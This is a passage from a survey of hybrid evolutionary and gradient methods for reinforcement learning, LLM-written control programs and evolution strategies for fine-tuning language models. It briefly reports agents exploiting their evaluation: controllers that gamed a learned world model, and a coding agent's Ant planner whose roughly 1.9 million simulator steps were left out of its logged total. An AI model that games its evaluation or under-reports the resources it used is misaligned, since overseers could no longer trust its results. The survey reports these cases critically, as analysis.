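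The critic comes from TD3, an improved version of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. The table gives average returns over ten runs. CEM, TD3 and the combination each ran for 1 million time steps, and ERL ran for at least that many.

| Task | CEM alone | TD3 alone | ERL | CEM with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 9,630 | 8,684 | 10,725 |
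| Hopper | 1,055 | 3,355 | 2,288 | 3,613 |
| Walker2d | 928 | 3,808 | 2,188 | 4,711 |
| Ant | 487 | 4,027 | 3,716 | 4,251 |
| Swimmer | 351 | 63 | 350 | 75 |

The combination did best on the first four tasks, though its lead over TD3 was small on Hopper and Ant. CEM scored low partly because the budget of a million steps allows only 100 generations, each with ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

A combined method can also do much worse than the better of its parts, as happened on Swimmer. Pourchot and Sigaud think the gradient is misleading on this task. Half of their population took no gradient steps, but the other half may have improved quickly at first and pulled the whole distribution towards a poor solution. ERL did better because it usually discarded the copied learner.

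### An archive of gaits

A designer may want many different good policies, for example so that a robot has another gait ready if a leg breaks. MAP-Elites, which Howard and colleagues used for walking machines, keeps the best candidate in each of many cells. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) studied PGA-MAP-Elites, a version that uses gradients, on four simulated robots. Each robot had about 1,000 cells, based on the share of time each foot touched the ground. Fitness rewarded forward progress and staying upright, and penalized energy use.

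In each generation, the algorithm picks random parents from the archive. Half of the offspring come from mutation and recombination. For two parents with weights p and q, the child is

p + σ₁ε + σ₂(q − p)N,

where ε is a vector of standard normal noise and N is a single standard normal number. The child therefore lands near a random point on the line through its parents. For the other half, the algorithm changes one parent by gradient steps. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these steps as moving the policy towards actions with a higher predicted return, according to TD3 critics trained on all the stored episodes. A child enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it beats the policy already there.

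The networks had about 20,000 weights. After a million evaluations, the summed fitness of the archive was higher than with MAP-Elites or TD3 alone on all four robots. This measure is unfair to TD3, which trains only one policy. But the archive's best policy also matched TD3's on two robots and beat it on the other two. Flageat and colleagues varied the share of each kind of offspring and found that both kinds mattered. The gradient was essential only early in the search, when it led to regions with high fitness.

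The robots started each episode in a slightly different position, so some policies got into the archive by luck. When the researchers retested every policy 50 times, the archives' value fell, but on three of the four robots it fell less for the version with gradients than for plain MAP-Elites.

When MAP-Elites improves policies with gradients from a critic that predicts only return, those gradients can move a policy into a different cell of the archive. For example, they may turn a policy that keeps one foot on the ground 10% of the time into a faster gait with 60% contact. If the cell for 60% contact already holds a better policy, the new one is discarded. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (Faldor, 2023) gave the critic the desired behaviour as an extra input, which raised the archive's total score by 82% on average. The same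 training also produces a single network that can perform the whole range of gaits on request.

### Evolving the settings of a gradient learner

Evolution can also work entirely outside the gradient learner, by searching over hyperparameters such as the learning rate or the penalty per joule of energy used. Designers usually fix these in advance, although the return at the end of training depends on them. Backpropagating through a whole training run to compute their gradients is rarely practical.

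In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters. Their method periodically replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, then randomly changes the copied hyperparameters and continues training. The score used to compare networks doesn't have to be differentiable or match the objective used for gradient descent.

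In one of their examples, the true score is

1.2 − (a² + b²),

where a and b are a network's two weights. Training, however, can only follow the gradient of

1.2 − (ha² + kb²),

where h and k are hyperparameters. Two networks start at a = b = 0.9. One has h = 1 and k = 0, so it reduces a to zero and never changes b. The other has h = 0 and k = 1 and does the reverse. Each ends with a true score of 0.39. But if the second network copies the first one's weights and hyperparameters, and the random change makes k positive, b starts to shrink as well and the score can approach 1.2.

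The same arrangement could handle a limit on peak power. PPO would train each robot with a penalty for the energy used at each step, while robots would be selected directly on peak power and the size of the penalty adjusted through selection. The designer would not have to retrain from the beginning for each new penalty.

Jaderberg and colleagues reported faster learning and higher final scores in 3D mazes, Atari games and StarCraft II. In machine translation, they selected networks by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and matched or beat carefully tuned schedules. With enough processors, the population takes no longer to train than one network, but training it uses many times as much computation. The method is also greedy, so it may discard settings that would help only later.

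### Evolving rewards and learning rules

Unlike hyperparameters, which are numbers, the reward and the learning rule are usually code. In systems such as Eureka and REvolve, a language model writes reward functions, and the search evaluates each one by training an agent with it. The search can then score the trained agent on a cost that is hard to learn from, while the reward function gives the agent more useful feedback during training. The step-by-step division of peak power in the first section is an example of such a reward.

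*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) extended REvolve to the learning rule itself. Each candidate is a program that computes a differentiable loss, and gradient descent on this loss trains the policy. A language model rewrites one component of a parent program in 65% of cases and combines two parents in the rest. The method favours a second parent whose code differs from the first's, because combining near-copies achieves little. The researchers banned critics and other standard mechanisms to encourage unusual rules.

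Testing each candidate rule required 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so ten generations took more than 12 days. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules written by GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and those written by Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 0.37 and 0.47.

One of the two best rules learns to predict the environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate these plans. On ten tasks, five of them new, it beat PPO on four, tied on two and lost on four. On Swimmer it scored 248, compared with 95 for PPO and 88 for SAC. On Walker2d it scored 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC. These scores are for the best policy found at any point in training, and performance often fell afterwards. The evolved rules also received an extra round of tuning. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge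 that the rules recombine known mechanisms.

### Evolving a prompt while training the weights

The system prompt, the general instructions a language model receives before each problem, also has no gradient. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) evolved this prompt while training the model's weights with a policy gradient.

Each round uses ten problems and three prompts, and the model writes five solutions per problem under each prompt. The policy gradient raises the probability of solutions that score above the average for the same problem and prompt. The same solutions also determine each prompt's fitness, so measuring it requires no further tests. A fixed copy of the model then compares successes with failures under the best prompt and proposes small edits. It sometimes also adds advice from prompts that did better on particular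 problems.

Scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because the weights and the problems change. The system therefore uses only the ranking within each round to update a rating for each prompt, much as in competitive games, and favours prompts with a high value of

rating + 2 · uncertainty.

A prompt rated 30 with an uncertainty of 2 gets a score of 34. Its untested offspring starts with the same rating but an uncertainty of 2.24, so its score is 34.5 and it is likely to be tested soon.

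Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-v3.1 on competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.3 | 36.5 | 48.6 |
| Prompt evolution only | 48.6 | 40.0 | 57.3 |
| Weight training only | 50.0 | 38.8 | 56.3 |
| Weight training, three times the solutions | 50.5 | 39.2 | – |
| Prompt evolution, then weight training | – | – | 58.1 |
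| Both together | 52.7 | 45.1 | 60.6 |

The fourth row shows weight training with 15 solutions per problem, the same number the combined method generates. Ordinary weight training generated five, and tripling that number added at most half a point. On BeyondAIME, whose problems are harder than those used in training, prompt evolution alone gained 3.5 points and the larger weight training run gained 2.7, while both together gained 8.6. On HMMT the separate gains were 9.3 and 11.2 points, but the combined gain was only 13.4, so the gains from the two methods partly overlapped.

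Most of these results come from single runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the combined method three times on BeyondAIME, where it averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the gain there is probably real. In a separate test of answering questions with a search engine, a smaller model reached 34.0% with prompt evolution, 44.2% with weight training and 48.6% with both. Evolving the prompts added about 20% to the training time.

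### A small search on learned features

Another option is to evolve few enough parameters for CMA-ES to handle. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, did this for a racing game that the agent saw only as images. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and used backpropagation to train two networks on them, without using rewards. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and the other learned to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the car's actions.

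The controller was a linear function of these features, with 288 weights and a constant for each of its three outputs (steering, acceleration and braking), or 867 parameters in all. A full covariance matrix for them has only 376,278 distinct entries, so CMA-ES could train the controller from the total reward of each episode.

The agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Without the prediction network, it averaged 632, or 788 with a hidden layer added to the controller. Earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had scored between 343 and 652. These comparisons show how much the features helped, but not whether a policy gradient would have trained the same 867 parameters equally well. The approach also depends on the features capturing the information that determines the reward, which isn't guaranteed because the networks learned them without using the reward.

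In a second game, the agent had to dodge fireballs, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model. When the model's predictions had little randomness, the controller survived 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than a random policy. In early experiments, controllers had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. More randomness made such tricks unreliable, and a controller that survived 918 steps in the model survived 1,092 in the real game.

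*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later version of ERL in which all policies share one network that extracts features from the observations, and each policy has its own linear layer that outputs actions. This version beat both DDPG and the original ERL on four robot tasks.

*Behaviour Distillation* reduced the search space by evolving training data. An evolution strategy changes a small set of made-up observation-action pairs. Gradient descent trains a network to output each pair's action when given its observation, and the network's return is the fitness of the set. As few as four pairs can be enough, which for a robot with 11 sensor readings and three motors means evolving 56 numbers, however large the network is. When the network always started from the same initial weights, this method beat an evolution strategy that evolved the weights directly on all eight simulated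 robot tasks, but it did not match PPO.

### Finding out which part helps

A combined method has the settings of both parts and usually some of its own. For ERL, Khadka and Tumer chose the share of protected networks, the number of test episodes and the interval between copies separately for each task. Testing every combination of three values for each setting would take 27 full experiments per task. Small design choices can also hide the effect of combining methods. Pourchot and Sigaud found that replacing one standard activation function in the policy network with another often improved results significantly, so comparing two methods is fair only if both use the same function.

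A hybrid may outperform each of its parts even if selection adds nothing, because several policies may explore better than one. To test this, Pourchot and Sigaud trained five policies with a shared TD3 critic and no selection. These scored 9,662 on HalfCheetah, 2,056 on Hopper and 3,934 on Walker2d. They did worse than the full method on all three tasks and worse than a single TD3 policy on Hopper, so selection probably contributed to the hybrid's advantage.

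CEM-RL also tested its method with DDPG, the learner used in ERL, in place of TD3. On Walker2d, ERL scored 2,188, CEM with DDPG scored 2,865 and CEM with TD3 scored 4,711. About a quarter of the improvement over ERL therefore came from the new way of combining evolution and gradients, and the rest came from TD3 being a better gradient learner. On Ant, CEM with DDPG scored 2,170, well below ERL's 3,716.

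Testing a system by removing one part at a time takes more runs when the system has more parts. In *AGAR*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that evolves programs with a fixed language model and four modules that guide the search. They explain that only removing one module at a time could show which modules help, but they don't report such a test because the differences were within the noise of three runs. Suppose a module adds 3 points and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4. With three runs of each version, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 32 runs of each version, or 160 runs to test four modules against the complete system.

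## 2023 to 2026: language models that write and revise control programs

Most random edits break a program, so much of the time in genetic programming goes to testing useless programs. Since 2023, researchers have replaced random edits with edits proposed by a language model, which has learned from a large amount of human code what a sensible change looks like.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tracked the results of a language model's edits to control programs over 360 episodes of Atari games. Every program ran without crashing or choosing an invalid action, but in 72% of the episodes the program scored lower than the best earlier one in the same run.

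Their clearest success was in Pong. An early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and often arrived too late. After receiving a record of the game, the model changed the target to `ball.y + 5 * ball.dy`, the height the ball will reach in five steps at its current speed. It also halved the distance at which the paddle stops moving, from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18. A random mutation could make the same change, but only by selecting the right variable, operations and place from a huge number of alternatives.

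### From FunSearch to control policies

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, put such edits into an evolutionary loop. They keep a pool of programs, show some of the best to a language model, ask for a better version, run the result and add it to the pool if it scores well. FunSearch rewrote one short function at a time, while AlphaEvolve could edit whole files. The model replaces mutation, and also crossover if its prompt contains several parent programs. Selection is unchanged, so the score can still be any number computed from a run.

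Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, applied a similar loop to simulated fluids. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run and revise code by itself, had to write policies for jets, heaters and moving walls. The search works as follows:

1. The pool starts with simple policies, such as one that does nothing or one that worked on an easier task.
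2. A check rejects any program that changes the simulator, uses hidden variables or loads a trained neural network.
3. The simulator runs each valid program. Its score, its actions and any failures go into a shared record.
4. The coding agent reads the record and writes several new candidates, which go through the same check and test.
5. When the simulation budget is nearly used up, the agent removes unnecessary parts from the best programs and tests them under new conditions.

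*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, published at ICLR 2026, also gives the model images of how a policy behaves. Its programs matched PPO on two control tasks.

In one of the fluid tasks, a thin film of liquid flows past five jets, which have to keep its surface even further downstream. The agent's program summarises the shape of the wave approaching each jet in a single number σ. Leaving out a small constant, the basic command for jet j is

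−0.3475 · 0.95ʲ · σ (11 steps earlier),

limited to between −1 and 1. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensor to the jet. The program then ignores very small commands and smooths the rest by mixing 16% of the new command with 84% of the previous one.

The programs outperformed the best of PPO, SAC and TD3 on eight of 13 tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the best program reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best neural network. Each search had the same number of simulation steps as the corresponding reinforcement learning run, including the steps used in tests that the agent abandoned early. The programs also could not use the simulator's internal state, so this is among the fairest comparisons from 2026.

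Explicit programs were also easy to adapt. To control ten jets instead of five, the agent kept the structure of the film program and changed a few constants, for example shortening the delay from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 episodes, the new version beat the best reinforcement learning policy. But more sensor information did not always help. With measurements from the whole flow around a cylinder, the agent's best program scored −0.33, worse than the −0.12 it reached with the ordinary sensors.

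The results depend heavily on the language model. On seven of the tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 0.98 with Anthropic's Fable 5, 0.88 with its Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI supported the experiments.

### Atari games and walking robots

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had earlier asked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. An early program almost never missed the ball but stopped at 387 points because the ball settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. The agent found the loop in a video and a log of the last few dozen steps. It added a rule that shifts the paddle's target after a long time without reward, which raised the score to 507. It then improved the program's prediction for fast, low balls, which raised the score to 839. Finally,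 it made the shift fade out as the ball approached the paddle, and the program reached the maximum score of 864.

He then ran the same method without human guidance on 57 Atari games, with two kinds of input and three repeats of each, for 342 runs. The agent could not train a neural network or look at the games' source code, and every step it used for testing counted toward its total. On a scale where 1 is a human player's level, the median score across games with screen images as input was 0.32 after 1 million steps, well above PPO's at that point. It rose to 0.81 after 9.7 million steps, below the 0.88 and 0.92 that two versions of PPO reached after 10 million.

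Taking the best of all six runs for each game raises the median to 1.18, but this overstates performance because it selects the highest of several noisy scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, one run earned 400 points with a fixed sequence of 86 multi-step moves that mostly did not depend on what was on the screen, so a small change in the game could make it fail.

For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent first wrote a rhythmic gait that scored 2,292. Adjustments raised this to 3,162 after 50,000 steps. The agent then added a planner, which tries small changes to the next few actions in a copy of the simulator and carries out the first action of the best plan. The final program averaged 6,006 over five episodes, with a total of 106,300 steps logged.

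That total leaves out the planner's own simulations. One version tested 48 plans of eight steps each before every action, or 384 simulated steps for each real one. Its five test episodes appear in the log as 5,000 steps, but the planner simulated about 1.9 million more. Garnier and colleagues would have rejected this program because their rules forbid copying the environment to look ahead. The score of 3,162 better reflects what the agent achieved with a program that only reacts. The same problem affects the HalfCheetah results, where a program with a planner averaged 11,837. SAC reached about the same score in the 2018 comparison without a copy of the simulator to plan with.

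### Written structure and fitted numbers

Language models are better at choosing which quantities matter than at finding the exact numbers to multiply them by. For continuous actions, Ahmed and colleagues therefore divided the work. The language model writes a list of features φ(o, t), calculated from the sensor readings o and the time step t, and the policy is

action = clip(W · φ(o, t)),

where W is a table of weights and "clip" keeps each motor command within its limits. For example, suppose the features are a constant 1, the body's tilt and a wave sin(ωt), and one motor has the weights 0.1, −2 and 0.5. If the tilt is 0.2 and the wave is at its peak, the command is 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.2.

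Augmented random search, the method of Mania and colleagues, then fits W using only whole-episode returns. The model writes six feature lists for each robot, and the result is the list that performs best after fitting. The model receives no scores for its lists, so the search over structure is only a choice among six attempts.

The strongest result was on HalfCheetah, where the median return was 3,959 and the robot ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid scored 473, mostly from the bonus for staying upright, and finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point. On Hopper and Walker2d, the programs scored 1,155 and 1,389. Linear policies that used the ordinary sensor readings had passed 3,400 and 3,800 on these tasks in 2018, although the test conditions may have differed. These results give little sign that the written features improved on plain sensor readings. Ahmed and colleagues did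 not use the same number of steps for each method on these robots.

For Atari, the language model wrote complete programs, including their numerical values, and had 20 episodes per game. Its programs beat PPO on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. PPO trained for 20 million steps, while the programs needed fewer than 60,000 on most games. The programs' reported scores are probably too high because each is the best of up to 20 episodes in a run.

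Separating a program's structure from its constants also helps when the environment changes. In Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the best programs survived 20,000 steps and still did so under stronger gravity. They failed under some other changes, but adjusting only their constants often restored full survival without another call to the language model. Reversed gravity, however, required a different program.

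### Giving the agent the source code

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the environment's code. This code contains the rules of movement and reward, which a reinforcement learning agent has to discover by trial and error. The finished control program still received only the normal observations.

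The coding agent could run 1,600 episodes per task, which is at most 40,000 steps in a task with 25-step episodes but up to 2.56 million for a walking robot. The reinforcement learning methods trained for 2 to 10 million steps. The coding agent beat the standard model-free method on 15 of 16 tasks. The table shows the average number of steps needed to reach a set target on five of them.

| Task | RL without a learned model | RL with a learned model | Coding agent |
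|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle, 3 against 5 | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Five agents spreading out | 3,066,667 | 2,433,333 | 3,158 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | not reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walking | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

The advantage is very large when a few rules can solve the task, but it almost disappears for two-legged walking, where the exact timing and strength of each movement matter. The agent also did worse than reinforcement learning when it had to build policies for simulated robots from recorded data alone. It averaged 59.9 on nine walking and running datasets, compared with 80.6 for the best other method. Some baselines in the main comparison were weak. DQN never succeeded on the door task, even after 10 million steps, and Zhang and colleagues note that DQN struggles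 when a task requires remembering what it saw earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent without access to the code. Its scores fell on eight tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on five, but it still beat the reinforcement learning baselines on the same 15 tasks. The code mattered most for the harder tasks. In two-legged walking, it raised the average from 236 to 296 and made the results much more consistent. The code also raised the score from 41 to 96 when the agent had to learn kitchen tasks from a dataset with few complete examples.

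### What the language model already knows

This test may understate the value of source code. The code for several of these environments has been public for years, so the language model may have learned it during training. If so, an agent without access to the files could still reproduce the spacecraft's reward rules or the published solutions.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues looked for such knowledge in cooperative games. Each coding agent had two hours to write a policy, without internet access or the simulator's source code, and its program then had to cooperate with one from a separate run. This is hard because partners that learn together often settle on arbitrary habits, just as some of Floreano's robot colonies signalled at food and others at poison. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, policies from ordinary reinforcement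 learning earned 172 points with their training partner but 36 with a partner from another run. For programs written by GPT-6 Astra, the scores were 198 and 191.

When asked, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens, but its programs cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than all the reinforcement learning baselines did. Coding agents also did well in two kitchens that the researchers had designed. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the result. General knowledge probably helps, since a model that has read about cooking and teamwork doesn't have to discover that one cook should fetch plates while the other watches the pot. That knowledge is still an advantage over a network that starts from random weights, and step counts don't include it.

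Programs may also benefit from inputs that already list the objects in a game. In Ahmed and colleagues' Atari tests, separate software gave the program the position, size and speed of each object, so it did not have to find the ball in an image. But Weng's agents wrote their own detectors for screen images and did better with them than with the game's memory, scoring 0.81 with images and 0.59 with memory. Object lists make the task easier, but programs can do well without them, at least in games with simple graphics. Weng doubts that an agent could write a program to recognise everyday photographs without a neural network.

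Programs written by language models also fell short in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and have to learn about their own hands from hints. Programs by GPT-6 Astra that followed a set of human conventions averaged 21.5 out of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, while recurrent networks trained by policy gradient scored about 24.5. Chirra and colleagues think it is hard to write explicit rules for drawing conclusions from a long series of moves. They then trained a network by policy gradient with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices. This network scored 24.3 with copies of itself, and when paired with bots that play like humans, it did better than either the program or a network trained by policy gradient alone.

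### A comparison with exhaustive search

In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a method that tries every short program, to test whether the model was a good way to search for programs. None of the comparisons above shows this.

All policies had to use the same small language, which has operations for measuring distances and directions, comparing them, and turning or moving the character. Exhaustive search first built the smallest expressions, then combined them into larger ones. It skipped redundant forms such as `(not (not A))`, which also removed every larger program containing them. A program's score was its worst result over 5 to 50 random levels, so the search could usually reject a bad program after one level, and it ran each program only 1.07 times on average.

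In a third method, a coding agent writes the outline of a program and leaves a gap. For example, the agent might specify that a character without a ball should fetch one, but leave a gap for what the character does after picking it up. An exhaustive search then tries every short expression that fits the gap and returns the best ones. Each method had 20 minutes for each of 14 games.

| Method | Average score (exhaustive search = 1) | Programs tested per game |
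|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Both combined | 1.23 | 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse can press a button to make cheese appear. Exhaustive search found that the mouse should keep pressing until the map is full before eating any cheese. The coding agent missed this plan and scored 9, while exhaustive search scored 12 and the two combined scored 14. When the researchers showed the agent the better program, it mostly attributed its failure to thinking about the task too narrowly and exploring too little.

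The ranking changes if simulation is slow. A run in most of the games lasts 3,600 frames, so counting one full run per program, exhaustive search used about 7 billion frames per game, the combination about 600 million and the coding agent about 2 million. Only the coding agent's total would be remotely practical on a real robot. The small language also put the coding agent at a disadvantage, because its only numerical constant is 2.5 and the agent could not adjust thresholds as it did in Breakout or the liquid film.

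Gumin and colleagues also trained PPO for 100 million frames per game. PPO had the highest average score, mainly because of two games in which it could press a button or hit a target much more often than the programs did. The combined method beat PPO in ten games, lost in three and tied in one. The scoring favoured the programs, because they were selected for their worst result while PPO learns to raise its average.

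The study did not test genetic programming. Gumin and colleagues expected it to perform poorly because in many of the games a whole population of random programs might score zero, leaving no differences in score to select on. They also wanted to avoid bloat, which exhaustive search does by testing short programs first.

### One agent revising one program

A coding agent that keeps rewriting a program performs evolutionary search if it uses scores to select which version to revise next. The (1+1) evolution strategy, for example, discards an offspring that scores worse than its parent and mutates the parent again. Ahmed and colleagues' Atari agent always revises its latest program, even if an earlier one was better. It saves the best program to return at the end, but this doesn't affect the next edit. Without selection between edits, the method is closer to repeated trial and error than to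 evolution.

This may waste many edits. In half of Ahmed and colleagues' runs, the best program appeared within the first five episodes, and the remaining 15 or so brought no improvement. Returning to the best program after each failure would be a simple change, but it could trap the search if that program has the wrong structure.

Weng's agents kept a new version only if its score did not fall, much as the (1+1) strategy does. The search for flow controllers is closest to ordinary evolution because it tests several candidates at a time and records them all. But the coding agent chooses which earlier programs to build on, and no fixed rule gives better programs more offspring.

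Coding agents also use information that direct search ignores. An evolution strategy receives only one number per episode, while the agent that played Breakout identified from the log that the ball was moving in a loop and which rule to change. This extra information is probably an important reason why coding agents need so few tests. Because they use it, their results provide little evidence about how well selection on scores alone would work.

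### The price of a program and its running cost

Language models are expensive to run compared with small neural networks, but a finished program runs without them. In the flow control experiments, the calls to GPT-5.5 cost an average of $11.90 per task. On the liquid film task, nearly all of the text the model processed was earlier material being reprocessed. If the finished program makes 50 decisions a second for a year, the $11.90 is less than a millionth of a cent per decision.

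Running the program also takes very little time. The Atari programs in *Code to Control* chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for a PPO network. A language model that chose every action took 1.29 seconds per action, too slow for a game that changes many times a second. This advantage applies only to programs that choose actions without planning ahead. Weng's planner for Ant has to simulate hundreds of steps before each action.

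A fair comparison of the search itself would count model calls as well as simulation steps. Weng leaves out the cost of the agent's reading and writing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this cost needs attention. Spending a few dollars on better candidates is probably worthwhile when the simulator is slow, as with turbulent flow. If millions of steps take only minutes, PPO can run more of them instead. Gumin and colleagues' combined method took 20 minutes, 91% of it on the language model, while PPO took 140 minutes per game.

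### Costs that the programs did not have to pay

Coding agents should suit non-differentiable costs well, because they can optimise any score and a designer can explain the cost to them in words. Yet none of these six studies added its own penalty for energy use, messages or program length.

Energy use affected scores only through the standard rewards of some tasks. HalfCheetah and Swimmer penalize large motor commands, and the spacecraft task penalizes fuel use. A policy gradient handles such per-step penalties well. Messages were limited only by the rules of Hanabi, where each hint uses one of a small supply of tokens. Researchers kept programs short by asking agents to simplify them or by testing small programs first, not by penalizing length in the score. In Gumin and colleagues' games, the largest programs from exhaustive search had 10 to 30 symbols, while those from the coding agent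 had up to 163.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing costs on a whole episode when they removed all intermediate rewards from four StarCraft battles, so that the reward depended only on the final outcome. The reinforcement learning method QMIX had won between 0% and 95% of its games with the normal rewards, but then won none. The coding agent won every game in three of the battles and 56% in the fourth, down from 85%. A coding agent might therefore cope equally well with a limit on peak power. However, the agent knew from its source code how to win a battle before it had played one, and it would need similar knowledge of what makes a robot's power surge.

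## 2025 and 2026: evolution strategies on language models with billions of weights

Until 2025, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not train a network with billions of weights. The largest networks trained this way had a few million weights, and Lehman and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per update for a humanoid policy with 167,000 weights. Vemula and colleagues' upper bound on the number of episodes grows with the square of the number of weights, so going from 167,000 weights to 7 billion would multiply the bound by about 1.8 billion. Researchers who evolved the weights of language models therefore usually searched over a small subset, such as 325 weights in the last layer.

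In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight in language models of up to 14 billion weights, with only 30 to 50 perturbed copies of the model per update. The models had learned language from large amounts of text before the search began. The results below come from the revised 2026 version of the paper.

### One round with 30 copies

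A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An episode is one complete answer, and the return is often 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so 30 perturbed copies would take up 420. Qiu and colleagues avoided storing them by changing one model in place. A round works as follows:

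1. The program draws 30 random seeds and shares them among the processors, each of which holds one model.
2. For each seed, a processor goes through the network layer by layer, generates that layer's noise from the seed, and adds 0.001 times the noise to the weights.
3. The perturbed model answers the training problems. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so differences in score come only from the weights.
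4. The processor resets its random number generator to the same seed, generates the same noise again and subtracts it, which restores the original weights.
5. The program standardises the 30 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. It regenerates the noise once more and moves the weights θ by

(α/30) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the standardised score of copy i, εᵢ is its noise and α is 0.0005.

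A processor needs memory only for the model and the noise of one layer. A policy gradient method has to store the model, gradients and the intermediate results that backpropagation uses. To test the basic method, Qiu and colleagues left out mirrored pairs, ranking and the other additions in OpenAI's version.

### Countdown and harder puzzles

Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a policy gradient method that needs no critic because it scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. Dr.GRPO is a variant that changes how GRPO normalises rewards and answer lengths. All methods generated the same number of answers in training. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test problems solved. For GRPO,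 it shows the best of three versions for each model.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
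| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES did best on all seven models, with the same settings for each. But the results for GRPO depend heavily on the software. On the smallest Qwen model, one implementation reached at most 0.5% and another reached 13.0%, a much larger difference than ES's lead of 0.9 points over Dr.GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tuned the weaker implementation separately for each model but ran the stronger one with default settings, so tuning the stronger one might reduce ES's lead.

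On standard mathematics tests, ES roughly matched published models trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO. The comparison somewhat favours ES because Qiu and colleagues chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by their scores on the same tests.

They also tried two puzzles that the original models almost always failed. On ARC-AGI, where a model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 0.2% to 29.5%. On Sudoku with 4-by-4 grids, a 3-billion-weight model improved from about 2% to between 66% and 70% (the paper gives two different figures). The experiments show that ES can learn these tasks, but not that it learns them better than policy gradient methods, because neither experiment included one.

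Later comparisons on easier problems found smaller differences. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, trained five models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Plain ES averaged 72.07% and GRPO averaged 73.26%. Their version of ES, which weights problems by difficulty and repeats some of them, averaged 73.53%. It took less time and memory than GRPO, even though GRPO trained only a small add-on to each model and ES changed every weight.

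### EGGROLL: cheap perturbations for a GPU

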